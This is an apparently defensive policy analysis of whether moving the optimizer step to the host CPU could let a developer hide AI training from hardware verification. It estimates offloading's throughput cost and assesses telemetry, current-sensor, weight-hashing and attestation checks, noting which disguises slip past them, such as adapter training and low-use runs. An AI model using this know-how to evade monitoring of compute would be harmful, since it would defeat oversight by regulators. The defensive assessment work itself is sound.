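| Ren and colleagues, PyTorch's Adam | One V100 accelerator | 10 |
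| Lian and colleagues, SuperOffload's Adam | One NVIDIA Grace processor | 13 |

The Grace processor, the host half of the GH200, updates weights faster than a V100 did. It takes 0.082 seconds per billion weights, about 1.6 times the minimum its memory speed allows, based on the earlier estimate of 26 bytes per weight. Better software would therefore not speed up that chip much. The slower hosts in the table may have more room for improvement, though at least one was already using the fast version of Adam.

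### From update time to slowdown

Suppose that nothing overlaps, so the accelerator waits while the host computes the update. If G is the time for the forward and backward passes, H is the host's update time and A is the accelerator's, then:

slowdown = (G + H) / (G + A) − 1

With the 10-billion-weight timings, H is 2.57 seconds and A is 1.00. If the forward and backward passes take 10 seconds, the step grows from 11.00 to 12.57 seconds and training is 14% slower. If they take 100 seconds, training is 1.6% slower.

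This estimate leaves out transfer time. The gradients and the new weights are 20 GB each, so each takes about 0.6 seconds to transfer at 32 GB per second. If neither transfer overlaps with anything, the slowdown rises to 26% for the 10-second case and 2.8% for the 100-second case. ZeRO-Offload sends most of the gradients during the backward pass, so its slowdown should fall between the estimates with and without transfer time.

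At the 40 trillion operations per second (TFLOPS) that Ren and colleagues report for a model of this size, one V100 processes about 6,700 tokens in 10 seconds and 67,000 in 100 seconds. Their throughput tests used 512 examples per step. If each example had 1,024 tokens, the most that GPT-2 accepts, the forward and backward passes would have taken 13 minutes on one accelerator. The slower update would have added only 0.2% to that time, so the test could not have shown much slowdown from offloading.

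Overlap changes the sum. With the delayed update, the host's work overlaps with the next step's passes, and the accelerator waits only for whatever doesn't fit:

wait = H + transfers − G, or zero if that is negative

For 10 billion weights, H and the transfers total 3.8 seconds, so they fit within a 10-second pair of passes. Ren and colleagues tested the delay with only 8 examples at a time, where the waiting is worst. The delay raised throughput by 12% to 59%, depending on the model, so ZeRO-Offload without it had been losing 11% to 37% of its speed to the wait.

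### The worst case

Lan and colleagues measured the 14-fold slowdown when fine-tuning the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 on four A100 accelerators. A step took 0.5 seconds without offloading and 7 seconds with ZeRO-Offload, and the accelerators were almost idle for up to 5 of those 7 seconds.

In their breakdown of the offloaded step, the backward pass took 2.0 seconds, the host's update took 4.6, and each 14 GB transfer took about 0.5. They calculate that even if the host could start its update as soon as the backward pass began, the accelerators would still wait 4.6 + 1.0 − 2.0 = 3.6 seconds in every step. The breakdown is hard to reconcile with the half-second step without offloading, because the backward pass alone takes four times as long. Copying gradients out may have slowed the backward pass, or the two figures may come from different settings.

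Either way, the steps were very small. An A100's peak speed is 312 TFLOPS, so four of them could process at most about 15,000 tokens in half a second. At one million tokens per step, the forward and backward passes would take at least 34 seconds, and an extra 6.5 seconds would slow the step by at most 19%. That is still a large slowdown, but the host in this test was one of the slowest in the table. A GH200's processor would have updated the 7 billion weights in about half a second.

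Yao and colleagues also found that ZeRO-Offload left accelerators idle part of the time. On GPT-2, average utilization (roughly, the share of time the accelerator spends computing) was 63.1% with offloading and stayed above 80% without it. If speed follows utilization, offloading cost at least a fifth of the throughput. For BERT-base, a small language model, they report 63% with offloading and 99% without it on an A100, which would put the loss at over a third. Utilization is a crude guide to speed, though, because an accelerator counts as busy even when it is working inefficiently.

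Much of that idle time came from the DeepSpeed library, not from offloading itself. DeepSpeed allocates and frees accelerator memory for the gradients at every step. When Yao and colleagues wrote their own version of ZeRO-Offload that kept this memory in place, its utilization came within 1.5% of their much more elaborate MemFerry system, while DeepSpeed's version was well behind both. MemFerry's advantage over DeepSpeed also shrank as the accelerator had more work to do, from 37% faster training on a 1-billion-weight model to 26% faster on a 6.7-billion-weight model.

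### The best case

Lian and colleagues report that SuperOffload trained up to 67% faster on a single GH200 than PyTorch without offloading. They tested models of various sizes with eight examples per step.

Part of this saving is real, because an accelerator that leaves most of the weight update to a host working in parallel doesn't have to stop its forward and backward passes to do the update itself. But the accelerator's own update takes so little time that the saving can't be anywhere near 67%.

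The larger part of offloading's throughput advantage comes from saving memory. The GH200 that Lian and colleagues tested has 96 GB of accelerator memory. Without offloading, the optimizer state takes up so much of it that PyTorch ran out of memory on models with more than 3.5 billion weights. Close to that limit, the developer has to process fewer examples at a time or discard intermediate results and recompute them in the backward pass. Lian and colleagues cite a loss of about 33% from recomputing. They exclude the repeated operations from their TFLOPS figures, so the full loss lowers the reported throughput of the run without offloading.

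If recomputing had slowed PyTorch by a third, then with enough memory to avoid recomputing, PyTorch would have run about 1.5 times as fast, and SuperOffload's 67% lead would have shrunk to roughly 12%. The 67% is also the best of several results, so the typical lead would be even smaller.

In larger tests on 4 and 16 GH200s, with models of 5 to 20 billion weights, SuperOffload was up to 83% faster than Megatron, a common system for splitting a model over several accelerators. It was up to 46% faster than ZeRO-2, which divides the gradients and optimizer state among the accelerators, and up to 37% faster than ZeRO-3, which also divides the weights. Lian and colleagues again attribute some of the gain to having room for more examples without recomputing, so the same caution applies.

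A student with one accelerator does get the 67%. But a developer with a cluster of modern accelerators who offloads to avoid detection, not to save memory, has no memory shortage to relieve. The right comparison for that developer is a run that already has enough memory.

### With enough memory on both sides

The closest test to that comparison is from 2021, when Ren and colleagues trained a 10-billion-weight model on up to 128 V100s, once with ZeRO-Offload and once with ZeRO-2, which handles the update the same way but keeps it entirely on the accelerators.

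| V100s | ZeRO-2, no offloading | ZeRO-Offload |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | Ran out of memory | Ran |
| 32 | Slightly slower | Slightly faster |
| 64 and 128 | Faster | Slower |

At 32 accelerators, ZeRO-2 could barely fit the model, and ZeRO-Offload was faster because its spare memory allowed larger batches. From 64 accelerators upwards, both had enough memory to run batches of similar size, and the traffic between accelerator and host made ZeRO-Offload slower. It still ran at over 30 TFLOPS per accelerator throughout, so the loss was not dramatic.

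That was on old hardware with a slow link. The most recent test is by Ahmed, Abdulah and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Energy Analysis of Multimodal Training on Grace Hopper Superchips*. They trained models with 7, 32 and 72 billion weights on video and text, using GH200s in the German supercomputer JUPITER, and compared runs without offloading, with ZeRO-Offload's method and with SuperOffload. SuperOffload raised throughput by about 5 to 10% and cut energy use by up to 9 to 14%, while total training time stayed about the same. They don't name the baseline for these gains in their introduction. If it is training without offloading, the result suggests a good offloading system on a fast link doesn't reduce throughput. If it is ZeRO-Offload, the result doesn't change the case for premise 3.

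The source of each measurement also matters. The three works with the most favourable results, ZeRO-Offload, SuperOffload and the JUPITER study, share a co-author, Olatunji Ruwase. The least favourable results come from Lan and colleagues and from Yao and colleagues, who were each presenting a replacement for ZeRO-Offload and so had a reason to show it at its worst. Lian and colleagues had the same reason when they measured 40 to 50% idle time for ZeRO-Offload on the GH200. Each team chose the settings in which its own system had the most to offer, though this does not make the numbers wrong.

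### Has the gap between accelerator and host grown?

Lian and colleagues attribute some of the idle time to hardware. They report that the accelerator's peak speed was 60 times the host processor's in the V100 server, 136 times in a later A100 server and 330 times in the GH200. A PyTorch post on SuperOffload gives a ratio of about 100 for the GH200, without the same breakdown.

Those ratios compare one accelerator with one processor, but the V100 and A100 servers have more accelerators than processors. The V100 server has sixteen accelerators and two processors, so its accelerators together have about 480 times the peak speed of the host. The A100 server has eight accelerators and two processors, and its ratio is about 540. The GH200 has one of each, so its ratio stays at 330. Counted this way, the GH200 is the best balanced of the three.

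In the early results, a single V100 running alone in its server could use both processors, a ratio of about 30, which is very favorable for offloading. A developer using every accelerator in the server would have a less favorable ratio, because the accelerators would share those processors.

Software seems to have been the bigger problem on the GH200. Lian and colleagues started from something close to ZeRO-Offload, training a 5-billion-weight model on one chip, and added their improvements one at a time:

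| Added at each stage | Throughput (TFLOPS) |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 116 |
| Adam rewritten for the Grace processor | 128 |
| Number formats converted on the accelerator | 144 |
| Host starts updating before all gradients arrive | 209 |
| Last few groups of weights updated on the accelerator | 239 |

Throughput doubled on the same hardware but still reached only about a quarter of the chip's peak of 990 TFLOPS, because the forward and backward passes themselves run well below peak. Updating weights early sometimes requires reversing an update, but these reversals add almost no time once training stabilizes. They are rare, and each took only about 2 seconds in the run with about 175 billion weights.

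### The price of moving everything

The highest figure in that table, 239 TFLOPS, is for a system that runs part of the optimizer step on the accelerator. For a developer who wants no trace of an optimizer on the chip, the relevant figure is 209 TFLOPS, which is 12% lower.

There is no figure for the same model without offloading, because 5 billion weights don't fit on one GH200 without it. The rough correction above put SuperOffload at most 12% ahead of a run with plenty of memory. Removing the accelerator's share of the update would leave the two about level. This estimate combines a best case, a cited average and a test on a different model, so it supports at most the conclusion that complete offloading on a GH200 probably doesn't ruin throughput.

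Offloading systems designed for speed often keep some weight updates on the accelerator. *Deep Optimizer States* tested different splits for a 10-billion-weight model and reached its highest throughput, 75 TFLOPS, with half the updates on the accelerator. Throughput fell to 71 TFLOPS with a third or a quarter there. This is because, on a machine with V100s, the accelerator side could update 35 billion weights per second, while the host could update only 2 billion and the link could carry only 3 billion. Lan and colleagues report that ZenFlow, which keeps the most important updates on the accelerator, runs 3.6 to 5 times as fast as earlier offloading systems in fine-tuning. Moving all updates off the chip to evade a test for optimizer activity therefore means giving up the fastest versions of offloading.

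### An estimate for a large run

These estimates extrapolate from small tests to a model with 400 billion weights, trained on 1,000 servers with eight H100s each. If the servers share the update equally, each server updates 0.4 billion weights per step. That would take 0.03 seconds at the Grace processor's speed of 0.082 seconds per billion weights, or 0.09 seconds at the 0.22 seconds per billion that Ren and colleagues measured on their Xeons for a model of 1 billion weights.

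The length of the rest of the step depends on the tokens. Using six operations per active weight per token and assuming that the H100s reach 40% of their peak speed, the update would add the following if nothing overlapped:

| Tokens per step | Passes, all weights active | Added by the update | Passes, 1 in 20 weights active | Added by the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.76 s | 4 to 12% | 0.04 s | 87 to 232% |
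| 10 million | 7.6 s | 0.4 to 1.2% | 0.38 s | 9 to 23% |
| 94.4 million | 72 s | 0.05 to 0.12% | 3.6 s | 0.9 to 2.5% |

The top right corner is unrealistic, since nobody would spread a 0.04-second step over 8,000 accelerators. The middle row is closer to practice for a model that uses all its weights. In Scher and Thiergart's example of a model with 405 billion weights, the update would add 0.5 to 1.4% to a step of 6.2 seconds. The overhead is larger for mixture-of-experts models because the host still has to update every weight, so they need very large steps to compensate.

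Scher and Thiergart regard a 20% training slowdown as a modest sacrifice for faking an accelerator's readings. Most of the plausible cases in the table have slowdowns well below 20%, and overlapping the update with the forward and backward passes would reduce them further.

Several things could push the cost up:

- **Repeated updates.** The estimate assumes that the run updates each weight once. If every copy of the model, spread over 128 accelerators, did its own full update, each host would have 25 billion weights to handle. That would take 2.1 to 5.5 seconds, adding 27 to 73% to a 7.6-second step. Sharing the update avoids this, but the servers then have to send one another the new weights, and the estimate leaves out the time for that.
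- **Slow hosts.** At the speed that Lan and colleagues measured, the update would take 0.26 seconds and add 3.5% to the same step.
- **Encryption.** Each host would exchange 0.8 GB with its accelerators in each direction. At the 10 GB per second that Asad and Grunseid measured in NVIDIA's confidential mode, and if all eight accelerators had to share that speed, the two transfers would take 0.16 seconds, longer than the update itself. The total cost would be about 3%. A verifier who insists on confidential mode would make offloading dearer, though not by enough to prevent it.
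- **Muon.** All the host timings are for Adam. Muon's matrix multiplications would take a host far longer.

Large runs could have delays that small tests don't show. All the accelerators in an ordinary run wait for the slowest one before the next step, so a run on 1,000 servers goes at the pace of its slowest host. Hosts also have other work, such as loading data, and small setup mistakes can slow training considerably. Lian and colleagues had to tie each training process to the right processor, because in servers with several GH200s a process can otherwise end up on the wrong chip and send its data over a much slower connection. They also note that the GH200's fast link can drop to 50 GB per second when the software sends data in small pieces. On JUPITER, the processor and accelerator in each GH200 share a limit of about 680 watts. The processor gets power first, so the operators cap it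 at 100 watts by default to leave enough for the accelerator.

There seems to be no published measurement of this slowdown on thousands of accelerators. Ren and colleagues write that ZeRO-Offload works from one device to thousands, but their tests stop at 128. Lian and colleagues compared throughput on at most 16 chips. Ahmed and colleagues had a machine with about 24,000 chips, but ran their tests on the smallest number of servers that could handle each model. The gap may exist because developers with thousands of accelerators usually have enough memory to do without offloading. The slowdown depends mainly on tokens per step and on how many weights each host has to update, so a verifier could measure most of it on a few hundred accelerators with the right ratio between the two. That test would miss delays that appear only at full size.

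## What the accelerator still shows when the optimizer step has left

Premise 4, that what stays on the accelerator does not look like training, is probably false for a run that trains a whole model. Offloading the optimizer step removes the lightest part of the work and adds heavy traffic between accelerator and host. However, none of the four detection studies described below reports a run with an offloaded optimizer, and one relies partly on the optimizer step to detect training.

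### The traces that stay

If only the optimizer step moves, the accelerator still runs the backward pass and exchanges gradients with other accelerators. It also sends gradients to the host and receives updated weights at every step. The table gives the sizes for a model with 70 billion weights, first when a developer trains all of them, then when the developer freezes them and trains an adapter 1% as large.

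| Trace | Training all the weights | Training the adapter only |
|---|---|---|
| Backward pass | Two-thirds of the arithmetic | About half of the arithmetic |
| Gradient exchange between chips | Full-size gradients, if the run uses several copies of the model | A hundredth as much |
| Gradients sent to the host | 140 GB per step | 1.4 GB per step |
| Changed weights sent back | 140 GB per step | 1.4 GB per step |

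The two transfers assume ZeRO-Offload's 4 bytes per weight per step.

The backward pass shows up mainly as energy use. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out that because of this pass, training on a given number of tokens takes about three times as much energy as running them through the model once. They argue that a developer can't remove this difference without giving up the weight update. But almost all of the extra energy goes into computing the gradients, and Adam uses so little that moving it to the host barely changes the threefold difference.

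Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as serving, but a verifier can use this difference directly only if it knows how many tokens the chip processed. The number of operations per byte read from memory doesn't reliably distinguish training either. Rahman and Tajdari measured it for 286 non-training configurations on one type of accelerator, and about 35% fell within the range for training. A test therefore has to look at how the chip's activity changes over time, or at what the chip holds in memory.

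### Checking that the weights stay the same

A server that only runs a model never changes the model's weights, so attested firmware could hash them when the server loads the model and again at random times, then report the hashes to the verifier. This would combine Shavit's random snapshots with Scher and Thiergart's suggestion to watch for changes in the weights.

This check still works after offloading, because the accelerator needs the new weights for its next forward pass. In the one-weight example, the accelerator holds 0.5, then about 0.50098, then 0.50146. The host computed both updates, but the hash of the accelerator's copy still changes after each step.

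Rounding can hide small updates to a weight as large as 0.5, but most weights in large models are much closer to zero, where 16-bit numbers are more finely spaced. Near 0.01, neighbouring numbers are about 0.000008 apart, so an update of 0.0001 moves the weight by about 13 steps. The hash changes if even one of the billions of weights changes.

The check also helps distinguish offloaded training from model loading. If the verifier keeps a list of approved models, a server that switches between them produces only hashes on the list. A training run produces a new hash at every step, and none is on the list unless the developer declared the run. A snapshot taken halfway through an honest load would not match any listed hash either, so the verifier should repeat the check before drawing a conclusion.

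The check covers only the memory that the firmware hashes, so an approved model could stay unchanged while another model trains beside it. The verifier must therefore also account for the rest of the accelerator's memory. Offloading makes this harder because it reduces the accelerator memory needed for a hidden run with 70 billion weights from 1,120 GB to about 140 GB, not counting intermediate results.

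### Why a small adapter is harder to catch

Adapter training leaves the main weights frozen, so their hash stays the same and the check passes. The adapter changes, but it takes up only 1.4 GB in the 70-billion-weight example. It sits in the same memory where an inference server stores data from users' conversations, which changes constantly for legitimate reasons.

A verifier could also require developers to declare and hash every adapter. This would deal with a server that switches between ready-made adapters for its customers, but it wouldn't find an undeclared adapter unless the verifier knew what each region of memory was for. Knowing this would probably require restricting the chip to approved programs.

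Offloading matters less for an adapter than for a full model. The adapter's optimizer state is 8.4 GB, which many accelerators could hold, so a developer has little ordinary reason to move it. The accelerator also still runs the backward pass, because training an adapter requires computing how the loss changes with each layer's input, back through the frozen layers. For each token, it does about two operations per frozen weight in the forward pass and two more in the backward pass.

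### What telemetry can detect

Rahman and Tajdari tested whether a chip's telemetry is enough to recognise training. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. They report 162 distinct workloads in the text, though one table adds up to 149. About 60% of the runs were training, many of them disguised, and the rest were inference or other work such as scientific computing and video processing.

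Once a second, they read nine signals from each chip:

- how busy its processor and its memory were, and how much memory was in use
- its power draw and temperature
- two clock speeds
- the traffic on the PCIe link to the host, in each direction

The classifier is a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on the answer. It classifies the readings in windows, usually 30 seconds long. It first separates AI work from everything else, then separates training from inference. The second step uses patterns over time, not absolute levels of power and memory.

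The classifier was 98.2% accurate, missing about 1% of the training windows and wrongly flagging about 3% of the others. In a data center with 10,000 accelerators doing only permitted work, a 3% error rate would flag about 300 at any moment. Rahman and Tajdari note that a regulator can move the threshold to miss less training but raise more false alarms, or the reverse. With ordinary workloads, the classifier was also at least 99% accurate on GPU models whose data they left out when building it.

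They then took the developer's side and built 20 families of disguise over five rounds, retraining the classifier after each. Some disguises changed how heavily the chip worked, some imitated other software, and some mixed training with inference. The fairest figures are those for disguises that the classifier had not yet seen:

| Disguised training, unseen by the classifier | Detected |
|---|---|
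| Four families spread over several GPUs | At least 99.6% |
| Single-GPU run that kept the chip lightly used | 59% |
| Full-model training, designed with knowledge of the classifier | 87% |
| Small-adapter training, designed with knowledge of the classifier | 43% |

After retraining on examples of a disguise, the classifier caught every run that used it. The multi-GPU result matters most for rules on frontier models, which need many chips. Rahman and Tajdari attribute that result to the traffic between GPUs, which a developer would also have to disguise. That traffic is still present when the optimizer step is offloaded.

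Their experiments used at most eight GPUs in one server, and the largest model they trained had 70 billion weights. They built their disguises in PyTorch and did not test an opponent who rewrites the lower-level software. Real data centers also run many kinds of work that the experiments did not include.

The paper describes none of the 20 families as moving the optimizer to the host. A few reduce the memory that training needs, but the paper doesn't explain how, so one of them may offload something. Because it reports no results for offloading, this case counts as untested.

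### Would idle time and host traffic help the verifier?

Offloading can leave the accelerator idle while the host works, for up to 5 of every 7 seconds in the small runs that Lan and colleagues measured. This lowers average power use, which could make training look like a lightly used inference server. Rahman and Tajdari's results for low use, 59% when the classifier hadn't seen the disguise, suggest that this is a real weakness. But they also tested runs padded with idle time, up to 95% of the total, and the classifier caught about 98% of those it hadn't seen. Long pauses at regular intervals may themselves be a sign of training, since users don't send requests on a fixed schedule.

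In a large run, the accelerators would show little idle time. In an estimated run with 400 billion weights on 1,000 servers, the host's update takes at most about 3% of each step, and readings taken once a second would mostly miss it.

The traffic to the host is much harder to overlook. In that run, each server's accelerators would send the host about 380 GB of gradients an hour and receive the same amount of new weights. Scher and Thiergart's whole pod needed at most about 0.3 GB an hour to serve text. Real inference traffic would be higher, because the host also sends instructions and other data to the chips, but two equal streams repeated at every step would still be unusual for a server that only answers questions.

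Ordinary training doesn't produce this traffic. Moving the optimizer therefore removes one sign of training but adds another, which appears in two of the nine signals that Rahman and Tajdari already record.

Their existing classifier might misclassify offloaded training as some other kind of work, because it may not have been trained on examples with heavy host traffic. Their experience with other disguises suggests that adding a few offloaded runs to its training examples would fix this. If the counter reports only the instantaneous rate once per second, it can miss short bursts, though ZeRO-Offload spreads most of its gradient traffic over the backward pass. An inference server that stores old conversations in host memory could also have heavy traffic in both directions, so volume alone would not prove training.

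The host's work also affects the server's power draw. On a desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared the GPU's reported power with readings from a smart plug at the wall. The rest of the machine drew 68 to 80 watts for ordinary AI and scientific workloads, but 180 to 230 watts for some disguises that happened to keep the CPU busy. The GPU's telemetry did not capture this increase. A plug or rack meter would help detect small offloaded runs. In the large run, however, the host's update is so brief that the extra 100 to 160 watts would average around 5 watts or less per server.

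### A test that does look for the optimizer step

The verification proposals discussed earlier contain almost no test for the optimizer step, but one recent experiment relies on it. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current sensor around the power cable of an NVIDIA H200 and recorded five seconds at a time. They tested 17 models with 4 to 21 billion weights. Using only the current, a random forest distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on held-out models.

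They found that the optimizer update "is what makes training stand out the most". Memory speed limits Adam more than arithmetic does, so the chip draws less power during the update than during the passes before and after it, and the current dips briefly.

Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four ways of disguising training. For each one, they trained the classifier on examples of the other disguises. It caught at least 99% of the runs for three of the four, but again did worse on adapter training mixed with inference, catching 48 to 88%. They then added a rule to detect the optimizer's dip, and detection rose to at least 98%.

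Premise 1 is true of that added rule, and offloading could weaken the rule. If the host computes the update, the accelerator produces no such dip. It may pause instead, but the rule ignores pauses in which the chip is idle, to avoid false alarms. Nobody has reported testing this. Until someone does, a verifier shouldn't count on the rule's extra detections if the developer can use the host.

The classifier without the rule seems to depend less on the optimizer. It caught every run disguised by breaking the update into small pieces, even before it had been trained on any disguised runs. That is only partial evidence, because the pieces still ran on the accelerator. The backward pass also draws current in a different pattern from the forward pass, and the classifier can use that difference when the optimizer runs elsewhere.

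The dip would be a less reliable sign in a very large run anyway. Gargiulo and Kulp's ordinary training steps processed at most 4,096 tokens, so every five-second recording contained a complete update. In Scher and Thiergart's example of a model with 405 billion weights, one step takes 6.2 seconds, so some five-second recordings would contain no update. A verifier of large runs would need longer recordings or a test based on the forward and backward passes.

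The gap is worth taking seriously partly because offloading Adam, if it did work as a disguise, would slow training relatively little. It would probably slow a large run by a few percent, whereas the disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested on four models slowed training by 28 to 69%.

### Comparing the chip with its declared work

A verifier does not need to define training if it records the permitted work and treats anything different as suspicious. Kimpson (2026) tested this approach in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, using the same kind of sensor, also on an H200. The detector learned only from recordings of a small model answering prompts and of the chip sitting idle. It then flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including five kinds of disguised training. It also caught all 188 short bursts of training that alternated with inference,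 with a typical delay of 3 seconds.

This approach should suit the offloaded case, since a new pattern of computing, copying and waiting wouldn't match the declared work either, but this is an inference. Kimpson counts a five-second window as training only if it holds a complete optimizer step, so the 99.9% result doesn't directly cover training whose optimizer steps happen elsewhere. Kimpson also ran training that discarded every update, and the detector flagged all of it, so the signal doesn't depend on the weights changing. However, the accelerator may still have computed the updates before discarding them.

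The tests used one GPU and a tiny model with 168 million weights. The detector raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted use, but the chip was idle for all but half an hour of that time. An alarm shows only that the work was undeclared, since the detector flagged scientific computing as well as training.

The recordings of permitted work are the detector's weak point. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 windows that set the alarm threshold, the detector missed every window of the most inference-like hidden run and raised no extra alarms to warn the verifier. Inspectors would therefore have to watch the recordings being made and make sure that no training was under way. If they watched only the accelerator, they might miss the host's share of an offloaded run, although its forward and backward passes would still take place on the chip.

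### Measurements without trusted readings

All the telemetry results depend on readings that nobody can forge. But software reads the chip's counters, and a developer who owns the machine controls that software. Gargiulo and Kulp warn that such a developer could substitute invented readings or replay those from an earlier, permitted job. Improving the classifier would not prevent either attack.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) examines what a verifier can still learn if it trusts neither the host nor the GPU. The verifier sends the chip a task with a known answer and times the reply. Three kinds of task keep the processor busy: searching for a number that satisfies a condition, doing a long chain of calculations that can't run in parallel, and multiplying large matrices. The chip replies more slowly if it is also running a model,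 and in the paper's tests, larger language models generally caused longer delays.

The fourth task checks memory. The verifier fills part of the accelerator's memory with random data, then at random times requests a calculation that needs all of it. On an H100 with 60 GB of such data, the reply took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the host's memory. A model with 72 billion weights didn't fit beside the data and pushed part of it out, which made the replies detectably slower. The memory check barely slowed the model, whereas the continuous tasks slowed it noticeably.

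These measurements show that a chip is busy or that its memory is full, but not that it is training. Monfared and colleagues tested them only against inference and give no error rates.

Offloading makes the memory check easier to pass. An 80 GB H100 would have 20 GB left beside the verifier's data. That is enough to train 1.25 billion weights at 16 bytes per weight, or 10 billion with ZeRO-Offload at 2 bytes per weight, before counting intermediate results. Offloading would affect the processor tasks much less, because the forward and backward passes would still compete with them for the same chip.

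Monfared and colleagues consider four combinations of trusted and untrusted hardware, including a secure host with an untrusted GPU. The verifier in the offloading argument trusts the attested accelerator but not the host, the reverse of that case. This verifier can do better than timed puzzles if the accelerator's firmware takes the readings itself.

### What the verifier has to trust

Rahman and Tajdari set three conditions for using their classifier against a developer who owns the hardware:

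1. The monitor reads the counters through a path that the developer can't alter, for instance inside the chip's attested firmware.
2. The chip signs the readings with a key built into the hardware, in a way that prevents replays.
3. Attestation covers the monitoring software, so that the developer can't swap in a classifier that calls everything inference.

Existing accelerators don't meet these conditions. According to Monfared and colleagues, a developer with control of the host can reset, forge or suppress the counters on current GPUs. An external current sensor avoids the problem but needs physical access to each machine and probably people on site to guard it.

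| Test | What the verifier must trust | Likely effect of offloading |
|---|---|---|
| Hashing the weights | Attested firmware that can find all the weights | None, if the weights stay on the accelerator |
| Rahman and Tajdari: telemetry | The chip's readings, their signature and the classifier | More host traffic to detect; idle time could help or hurt |
| Gargiulo and Kulp: current, with the added rule | The sensor | The rule may fail; the rest of the classifier probably loses less |
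| Kimpson: comparison with declared work | The sensor and the recordings | Probably still raises an alarm |
| Monfared and colleagues: timed tasks | Neither the host nor the GPU | Memory check easier to pass; processor tasks little changed |

A cloud customer is easier to monitor than someone who owns the hardware, because the customer doesn't control the accelerator or the software that reads its counters. The provider can therefore collect telemetry from the accelerator and measure power for the whole server, though confidential computing may limit what the provider can see.

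Ansari warns that classifiers work only while training and inference have distinct signatures, which may not last as their designs converge. Better sensors won't help if that happens. This problem is separate from offloading and could be larger.

### Attesting the host as well

The verifier's simplest response to offloading is to require attestation from the host too, and to compare the software in the host's launch report with an approved program for serving models. An approved program would contain no optimizer, so the developer couldn't run one there without changing the report.

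A launch report doesn't cover code loaded later. The approved program would have to block any other software after it starts, and the host's own security would have to enforce this. The optimizer could also move to a second, unattested server. The gradients and new weights would then have to travel between servers, under the traffic limits described earlier. At Scher and Thiergart's suggested 125 KB per second, sending 140 GB of gradients would take 13 days, and returning the new weights would take another 13.

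The verifier needs reports only from hosts attached to registered accelerators, so Shavit's objection that host processors are everywhere has less force here. A more serious objection is that the protected environments on processors have a poor security record. Monfared and colleagues list several practical attacks on Intel's and AMD's environments, and cite a cheap attack that also affects NVIDIA's confidential mode. NVIDIA does not claim that this mode protects against advanced physical attacks, yet a developer under inspection may well own the machine and so have physical access to it.

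With ZeRO-Offload, attested accelerator firmware could hash the weights and count the bytes crossing the accelerator's end of the link without relying on the host's reports. Host attestation is therefore more useful as a second layer. A verifier would need the host's cooperation much more for systems such as MemFerry that also keep weights on the host.

### A processor in the same package

When an accelerator and its host processor share a package, as in NVIDIA's GH200, a registry that tracks the accelerator also tracks the host, so the verifier knows which processor to request a report from. One power meter can cover both chips.

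The link between the GH200's processor and accelerator is harder to observe from outside. No cable runs between the two chips for an inspector to tap, so the verifier has to rely on the traffic data the chips report. Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry measures PCIe traffic, but these chips exchange data over a different, much faster connection, so the PCIe counters might not register an offloaded optimizer. The nine GPU models they studied did not include the GH200.

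The same connection reduces the overhead of offloading. Although the processor shares a package with the accelerator, it runs its own firmware and operating system, which a valid report from the accelerator would not cover unless the manufacturer designed one report for both. A verifier should ask for that combined report and for a counter on the internal link, signed by the accelerator's firmware.
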